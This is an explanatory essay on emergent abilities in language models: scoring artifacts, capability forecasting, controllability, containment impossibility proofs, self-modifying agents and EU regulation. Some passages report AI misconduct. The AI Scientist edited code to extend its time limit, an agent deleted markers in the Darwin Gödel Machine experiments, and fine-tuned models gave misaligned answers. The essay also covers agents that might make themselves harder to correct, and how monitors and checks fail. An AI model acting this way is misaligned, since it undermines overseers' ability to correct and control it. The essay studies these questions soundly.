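In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many jumps in ability come from scores that give no partial credit. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with independent probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵, while the average number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p).

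| Chance that each token is right | Whole answers right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs fast. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only an approximation.

The same reasoning makes the GPT-3 figures look less strange. If a sum has three digits and each digit is right with probability p, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The rise from 0.43 to 0.93 is still big, but the largest model had about 13 times as many weights as the middle one.

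Small tests make new abilities look more sudden than they are. A model with a 25% chance of getting each token right will get a five-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions for two arithmetic tasks, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. They also rescored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens, and the sudden jump became a smooth improvement.

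More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two scores. One required the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right option as the most likely. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answers.

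Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a set was classified correctly.

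This is strong evidence that scoring caused many of the reported jumps, although Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. CSET adds that an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since an almost correct sum is still wrong. It also points out that researchers devised the smoother scores after they had seen the jumps, which is much easier than finding the right score for an ability that no model has yet.

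### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared more than 30 models by training loss instead of size. They trained the models, which had 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematics problems in each language, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, since e^−2.2 ≈ 0.11.

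Du and colleagues still found the turning point on the exam questions when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which changes continuously. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model has got better at the task.

Models with the same loss also did equally well whatever their size, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one. This only holds for models trained on the same text, because changing the text changes what a given loss means. For the same reason, 2.2 isn't a universal threshold.

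#### Two groups of training runs

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can easily miss another kind of jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

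Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%. If the chance of success at three increasing model sizes is 20%, 50% and 80%, the average score rises smoothly from 18% to 45% to 72%. But someone who trains one model of each size may see 0%, 0% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears at the largest size.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring hadn't created them. The models also had to be a minimum size, since those with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were.

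To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, replaced its last layers with random ones in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. One group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored 25% or more. When the model had 1.5 billion weights, all 80 copies scored around or above the level of guessing. Much of the split comes from whether a copy learned the answer format, which is a less interesting ability than addition. Nobody can afford to train the largest models 80 times to see whether they split too. Without such repeated runs, it's also unclear whether the ability of a model to edit its own weights appears suddenly, since it has been seen only in the largest of four models from one family.

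#### Circuits that form abruptly

Abrupt changes also happen inside a network during training. Induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated pattern, form over a short period early on. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tests whether one can predict when this will happen.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. The ability to copy repeated patterns appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. It depends on an earlier head that copies information about each token into the vector of the next token. This head became detectable about 975 steps before the ability did, or roughly 15% of the training run. Howe used half the runs to set the width of a 300-step forecast window, and the window contained the step at which the ability appeared in all 15 of the others. The same rule worked for all 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs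 on a different artificial language.

But the delay wasn't always 975 steps. Halving the learning rate more than doubled it. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the component typically appeared after 84% of the time the ability took to appear.

Howe also designed a language in which the component was useful for another reason. The component then formed in all 10 runs of a group that could never learn to copy, so the simple rule gave 10 false alarms. All 10 disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. Howe's results show that an abrupt change can be predictable, but only if researchers already know which component comes first, and they don't know this for most abilities of large models.

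### Forecasting a large model from smaller ones

Training loss is the easiest quantity to forecast. Researchers fit a formula called a scaling law to small models, usually

L = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. They then put in the N and D of the planned model.

Fitting the law takes more care than researchers used to think. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted it to models with only 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, for each size, they saw no law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so a poorly tuned one can hide the trend. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fit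 grow as the forecast extends to larger models.

#### From loss to test scores

A forecast of a model's loss doesn't directly show what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of existing experiments, found that test scores usually followed no predictable law. Some jumped, some fell as models improved, and some showed no trend. The survey cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

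Later results are more encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy Q directly from training compute C, the total amount of calculation used in training:

−log Q = A/Cᵅ.

Here A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. Suppose that ten times as much compute halves the right-hand side. Halving the logarithm of a number means taking its square root, so under this one rule accuracy would follow an S-shaped curve, rising from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75% with successive tenfold increases in compute.

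Krajewski and colleagues predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used to make the predictions. Across twelve tests, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They left out models that scored within 5 points of random guessing because those results were too noisy, so the method predicts how an ability will improve after it has appeared.

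Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models to forecast how scores on different tests develop. Its average error on 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models that weren't in its training data.

Forecasts across larger gaps in compute are possible in favourable cases. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. This case was favourable because the smaller models could already solve some of the problems, and because an average was being predicted. On individual problems, performance sometimes got worse as models grew before it improved. In a different set of tests, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language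 Models* (2025) found that forecasts were useful only when they drew on models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

#### Predicting an ability before any model has it

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled the harder case, in which every available model is still guessing. Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models:

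1. They took versions of a 3-billion-weight model saved at different points in its training. Given only a few examples in the prompt, these models did little or no better than guessing.
2. They fine-tuned copies of each version on different amounts of data from the task. With more data, the ability appeared at an earlier point in the original training, when the loss was still higher.
3. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

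The researchers checked their predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tests, the loss at which they predicted the ability would appear was within 0.1 of the true value. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict this successfully from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear, but the other two tests required models trained with about half. For Meta's LLaMA 2 models, they predicted that the ability to solve a set of difficult programming problems would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this prediction because the largest LLaMA 2 model has only 70 billion weights.

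A factor of four is useful to a developer planning its next model, but it gives little warning of a dangerous ability. The method also works only if someone has thought of the ability and written a test for it.

Even an accurate forecast of a newly trained model's abilities can understate what people will later get it to do. Asking a model to reason step by step can make it much better at mathematics without changing its weights. Wei and colleagues found that this technique helped only models with about 100 billion weights or more, so tests on smaller models would have suggested it was useless. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent evidence that further training after the initial stage often draws out abilities a model already has. As a result, models trained with similar amounts of compute can perform very differently.

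### Why smooth progress still surprises people

A developer that knows how much compute and text its next model will use can forecast the model's loss well and its scores on familiar tests to within a few points, at least for a model several times larger than those it has. People outside the company usually want to know what AI will be able to do by a certain date, so they also have to guess how much companies will spend, how training methods will improve, and how soon new models will come out.

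Such forecasts have a poor record. In a competition CSET describes, forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests in 2022. Their next forecasts, for 2023, were much more accurate.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared 18 months of more recent forecasts with actual results. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecast for 2026 was higher than most, but models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

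AI researchers forecast this badly too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Some forecasts held up. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd also predicted that by the end of 2026 models would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person about six hours, which seems on track. Most forecasters expected three hours, a level models reached in April.

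Todd gives two reasons for the low predictions. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so the forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after another year and a half. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will reach 32%, about three times the forecast, without any sudden change in the model.

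Usefulness can change even faster than a test score. An agent that has to get 20 steps right in a row will finish about 12% of its jobs if each step succeeds 90% of the time, but 82% if each step succeeds 99% of the time. A company that gave up on the agent at the lower rate could easily conclude, on trying the next version, that a new ability had appeared suddenly.

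## Is emergent behaviour beyond control?

In 1960, two pioneers of computing disagreed in the journal *Science* about whether people can control a machine that learns. The mathematician Norbert Wiener started the exchange with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which discussed programs that played checkers. These programs scored each possible move by giving numerical weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility. A program that learned would occasionally stop, review past games, and calculate which weights best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

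He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late. If a factory's program maximises the output of bottles, the owner may be able to switch it off and still be bankrupted by unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program, replied that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to an extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. In his view, any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified.

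Samuel was right about where the behaviour comes from. A checkers program's final weights follow from its starting weights, its games and an update rule that a person wrote. But people can write such a rule without knowing what behaviour it will produce, and the programmer lost to the program.

Wiener was right that control depends on timing, but a programmer who lost a game to a program hadn't lost control of it. The programmer could still switch it off, restore the old weights or change the factors. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. That was fair for the computers of the time, but it didn't answer the argument about speed, which gets stronger as machines get faster.

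### Predicting, explaining, steering and stopping

Wiener and Samuel were partly talking about different things. "Control" can refer to at least four abilities:

- **Predicting** exact behaviour means knowing in advance what the system will do.
- **Explaining** it means knowing what causes the behaviour, well enough to say what would change it.
- **Steering** means moving the behaviour towards a goal, for example with a prompt, new training or a different reward.
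- **Stopping** means halting the system, or withdrawing it, before it does serious damage.

People often have some of these abilities without the others. Meteorologists can predict and explain a hurricane but can't steer or stop it. The small network that learned to add gave predictable answers before anyone could explain how it worked. OpenAI didn't foresee that an update would make GPT-4o flatter users, but it could still reduce the flattery and then withdraw the update. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop the copies on other people's computers, however well it understands the model.

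Most meanings of "emergent" concern prediction or explanation. Even if nobody foresaw a behaviour, claiming that nobody can control it requires a further reason why people couldn't steer or stop the system. Wiener gave speed as one such reason.

### Can a user steer a model to any output?

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots, has exact definitions of what it means to steer a system. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Apple researchers, applies them to conversations with language models and image generators.

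A conversation begins in some state x₀, such as an opening message. At each turn, the user sends an input from a set U of allowed inputs. After t turns, someone measures a feature y of the model's output, such as its length. The reachable set is

R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some sequence of inputs from U produces y at turn t}.

Reachability describes which outputs a system can reach from one starting point. A system is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting point after some number of turns.

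Cheng and colleagues give a small example. A conversation starts with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey", and the user then asks for a sentence with a length from 1 to 10. Suppose the model can produce each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three of the four openings. Each of these lengths is reachable from some opening, but none is controllable, because each fails from one opening. If the user accepts failure from a quarter of the openings, all four lengths count as controllable.

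#### How many conversations are enough?

Nobody can try every possible input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set from random samples. Suppose there are N kinds of output, and each has a probability of at least p. One sample misses a particular kind with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any of the N kinds is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, a tester needs

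m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

With two kinds of output, safe and unsafe, and with p = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to 368 samples. The formula works without any knowledge of how the model works, so it is useful for systems that nobody can explain. But it doesn't cover outputs rarer than p. An unsafe reply that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 69% chance of not appearing in the samples. The samples also have to resemble real use, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

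#### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, an automated user asked three open models, with 3 or 4 billion weights, for a story at a particular level of formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate model scored each story. The user then told the model that wrote it whether the story was too formal or too informal, and asked again, for up to five turns. The researchers counted a level of formality as controllable if a model could get close to it from at least 90% of the openings.

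Without worked examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B still wasn't. The models often overcorrected, becoming much too formal after the user complained that they were too informal, or the reverse.

A model can be fully controllable without doing what the user asks. If a model reversed the formality scale, writing at 0.8 when asked for 0.2 and at 0.2 when asked for 0.8, a user could still get any level by asking for its opposite. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the request and the result. For Qwen3-4B with examples, the median gap was only 0.09. In a separate test without examples, on Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, controllability improved with size, but even the largest model missed the requested formality by about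 0.25, compared with an average of 0.33 for choosing a formality at random.

Results on other tasks varied widely. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect when asked for an odd or even number, or for a string of a given length. The image generator that counted best was typically off by 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20. The image generators were worse at putting an object in a requested place.

These models were small, and the user could steer them only with prompts, whereas a developer can also retrain a model or filter its output. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their guarantees don't carry over to a different set of inputs. Still, the larger models were easier to steer, the opposite of what one would expect if the abilities that come with scale made models uncontrollable.

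Controllability can also be a safety problem. If users can steer a model to every output, they can steer it to instructions for making a weapon. Developers want users to be able to steer the model to useful outputs, but want harmful outputs to be unreachable from any starting point.

### Does control require prediction?

Some researchers argue that controlling advanced AI is impossible in principle. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people can't consistently predict the exact actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. Anyone who could predict its every decision could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it's smarter.

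The argument works best for predictions people make by thinking about the problem themselves. A person could calculate a model's output from its weights without matching its intelligence, but this would take far too long to be useful, so in practice the obstacle is again speed.

Exact prediction isn't always necessary. An amateur playing a top chess engine can't predict its next move, but can be almost certain that it will win. The amateur can predict the result from the engine's goal and skill, but foreseeing the defeat doesn't prevent it.

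A better reason for optimism is that people can limit actions they can't predict. If the software around a chess engine accepts only legal moves, the engine can't move a rook diagonally. This limit works whichever move the engine selects. But the designer has to know what to limit, which is easy in chess and much harder for an agent with a web browser and a command line. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. The AI Scientist, for example, tried to extend its time limit by editing the code that set it.

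### Can a checker recognise every harmful program?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) gives another impossibility argument. It proves that, even with a perfect definition of harm, no checker could decide for every program and input whether running it would harm anyone.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping if the prediction is that it won't. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it couldn't work for every program.

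To connect halting with harm, take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. When T finishes, do something harmful.

The new program causes harm exactly when T halts on I. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proof is correct, but it's about a checker that has to judge every possible program. Many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints a word and stops. The proof also doesn't involve learning or emergence. The program it uses has two simple steps, and the same theorem applies to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety.

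They also acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains. They reject this approach for superintelligence because such a system would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the whole world as input. That may be true of the most ambitious systems. But an operator can refuse to run any program that the checker can't clear, so the checker doesn't need to reach a verdict on every program.

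#### What a cautious gatekeeper can do

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines the drawbacks of that choice. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle pictures as opening a safe. If a program breaks the rule, the gatekeeper can find out by running it in isolation for long enough. But no method can confirm the compliance of every program that obeys the rule, since a program that has not yet opened the safe may open it at the next step.

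For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as open in November 2026, no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. In a test, it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe, but this doesn't prove that it never will.

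A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the whole period. No method can reliably answer much faster for every program. A program can run the gatekeeper's check on itself and then do the opposite of what the check predicts, so a check that finishes early enough for the program to act on the result will be wrong about that program.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs to measure how often ordinary ones are unsafe, and found that only 1.6% were. Among the longest programs, with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. Random programs are a poor model of what an AI agent writes, but the results suggest that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed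 to fool the checker. Whether an AI system is trying to deceive its overseers therefore matters more than whether its behaviour is emergent.

A checker that never admits an unsafe program has to reject some safe ones. The simplest rule is to reject any program that contains the forbidden operation, even if the program would never carry it out. Among small artificial systems, this rule admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three possible states, but only 47.3% of those with five. In real software, a verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating system's core, also rejects some safe programs because it admits only those it can prove safe.

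*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from undecidability, arguing that any sufficiently expressive AI will show "irreducible and unpredictable behavior". The halting problem doesn't show that everything such a system does is unpredictable. For example, a computer that can run any program can also run a calculator, whose answers are predictable.

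#### Building systems that people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the proof about arbitrary programs and recommend building AI from parts with proven properties. Many neural networks already have the useful property of always halting, because a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation on each input.

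An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and in principle someone could test them all. In practice this is hopeless for a language model, because even a 300-bit input, or about 37 characters, has around 10⁹⁰ possible values.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A "judge" program receives the network's input and output. If the judge approves, the output goes through. Otherwise, the software replaces it with a harmless output that the judge is known to accept. The system can never release an output that the judge rejects, whatever happens inside the network.

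This design avoids the halting problem, but people still have to specify exactly what they want, and the guarantee is only as good as the judge. It's easy to write a judge that keeps a probability between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every harmful piece of advice. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Agents add another difficulty because they can write and run new programs, which may not halt unless the operator sets a limit.

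### Emergent misalignment

The impossibility proofs are about what could happen with some program. Emergent misalignment better shows what happens when a real model behaves in a way nobody foresaw.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. It gave misaligned answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

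The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests in which the user said it was for a computer security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the first case was that it was secretly harming its users.

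Researchers at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the model's internal activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. A few features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) had become more active. The most important one normally responds to morally questionable characters in text. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model made such answers rarer. The researchers also undid most of the damage with ordinary fine-tuning on only a few hundred harmless examples.

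Nobody predicted emergent misalignment, but within months researchers had partly explained it and could steer the model back. This is strong evidence that unforeseen behaviour can sometimes be controlled. It also helped that the change was broad, because if one internal feature affects many kinds of bad behaviour, a small correction can improve them all at once.

#### Finding the problem first

But the researchers in these experiments knew that something was wrong and what to look for, and a developer may not. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) shows how well a cause can be hidden. In that study, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder).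 Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Someone who inspected this data would see only harmless lists of numbers, so a developer has to test the trained model as well as its training data.

Tests of the model can also fall short, so a developer may not know that it needs correcting. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. However, it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

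Corrections can also change less of a model's behaviour than they appear to. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Betley and colleagues saw the opposite problem, in which narrow training produced broad harm. In both cases, developers can't yet reliably predict how far the effects of training will spread. A model that passes its tests after a correction may therefore still misbehave in situations the tests didn't cover.

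### Why tests expire when a system changes

Even a perfect test applies only to the version tested. Suppose the model with a single weight, which returns wx, must never return more than 10 for inputs up to 4. With w = 2, its highest output is 8, so it passes. The user wants 3x, and an update raises w to 3. The model is now more useful, but it returns 12 for x = 4, so it would fail the same test.

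People can rerun the tests after they update a system, but a system that changes itself may change many times between tests. Its changes can also have side effects that nobody thought to test for. For example, the strategies one coding agent saved made it more willing to write harmful software.

#### Can people still correct the next version?

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) warn that a system may keep behaving well while becoming harder to correct, which ordinary safety tests could easily miss. They call a self-modifying agent "teachable" if it can still learn from human corrections after any series of changes it's allowed to make.

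An agent could lose this ability by changing how it learns. Suppose it learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and each change to its learning procedure halves the weight it gives to corrections. After ten changes, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The agent may still behave exactly the same on today's tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent might have an incentive to make such changes if corrections tend to lower its reward.

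An agent could also change what it's able to represent. Suppose people correct a model's answer for x = 1 from 2 to 3. If the model has a single weight, w, then w has to become 3, which also changes its answers for every other x. If the model has rewritten itself as a table with a separate entry for each x, it can change only the entry for 1. Both versions give the right answer for x = 1, but only the first has learned anything general.

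This idea underlies the formal part of their argument, which comes from earlier work by the same researchers. The capacity of a family of models is, roughly, how many different patterns its members can fit. Learning theory can guarantee that a model will generalise from a limited number of examples, whatever the data, only if that capacity has a limit. An agent that modifies itself moves from one family of models to another, so the guarantee holds only if a single limit covers every family it could reach. Without such a limit, the agent may treat each correction as an isolated exception.

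The argument shows that self-modifying systems aren't guaranteed to stay teachable, but not that they will become unteachable. Large language models have enormous capacity, yet a few hundred examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment across many subjects.

Wang and colleagues' experiment adds little. They trained a small classifier up to a fixed limit and let another copy continue past it. The two reached almost the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%. The researchers then gave both the same correction, which improved the first copy's score by 0.0050 and the second's by 0.0044. These improvements varied by 0.0039 and 0.0033, far more than the difference between them. The second copy had also only trained for longer, without changing its own way of learning.

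#### Is lasting safety impossible for a system that changes?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the stronger claim that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to other questions about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can always tell which are which.

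Suppose a procedure turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita considers whether a program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. Under certain conditions on the procedure, the answer depends only on the program's behaviour, and it is yes for some programs and no for others. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide the question for every program.

This theorem doesn't justify the stronger claim. In practice, people want to know whether a program they have already found safe will stay safe, and this can be much easier to answer. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, so a checker given a safe program can always correctly output "unsafe" for the next version.

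The weaker claim that some kinds of self-modification defeat every checker does hold. Suppose a harmless agent is about to replace itself with a new program that runs program T on input I and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T halts on I, so Alfonseca and colleagues' proof applies.

Other kinds of self-modification preserve a safety property. Suppose a filter outside the one-weight model replaces any output above 10 with 10, and the model can't change the filter. However often the model changes w, the user will never receive an output above 10. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. People can therefore prove that a property will last even if a system keeps changing its behaviour, provided that something the system can't edit enforces the property.

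People have to test each new version for properties that no filter can enforce. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the new version is already acting while they test it. That's true if it goes live immediately, but an operator can keep it in a sandbox until the tests are finished, as Cursor does when it evaluates each candidate for its coding agent before release. This delays each release, and the tests can still miss something.

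Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change: it must maintain or improve performance, and it must leave the agent teachable. To check the second, a tester could give a copy of the new version a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections didn't cover. Whatever enforces these conditions has to be somewhere the agent can't edit, unlike the markers that an agent deleted in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments.

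## How does the law treat systems that change after release?

The law mostly lets a system change after release if its maker planned the changes and assessed them beforehand. The European Union takes this approach to high-risk AI, and the United States to medical devices. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, China has listed learning beyond human expectations among the features of an unacceptable weapon. All three approaches deal with retraining more clearly than with agents that edit their own instructions.

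### Does an AI system have to learn while in use?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that let a system change while in use.

Software doesn't have to keep learning to count as AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission explains that the word "may" in the definition makes adaptiveness optional, so a chatbot with frozen weights can still be an AI system. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but it's hard to read "may" any other way.

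The Commission adds that a system that has adapted may respond differently to the same inputs. But different responses don't prove that a system has adapted, since random sampling can vary a chatbot's answers even when it has learned nothing.

### When a change needs a new assessment in the EU

The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to high-risk AI, which includes systems used for certain listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, evaluating students or scoring people's credit. It also includes AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these requirements. They will apply to the listed purposes from 2 December 2027 and to the regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

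A system already on the market by then will be subject to these duties only if its design later changes significantly, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

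Under an explicit exception, changes to a system that keeps learning aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed these changes. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment.

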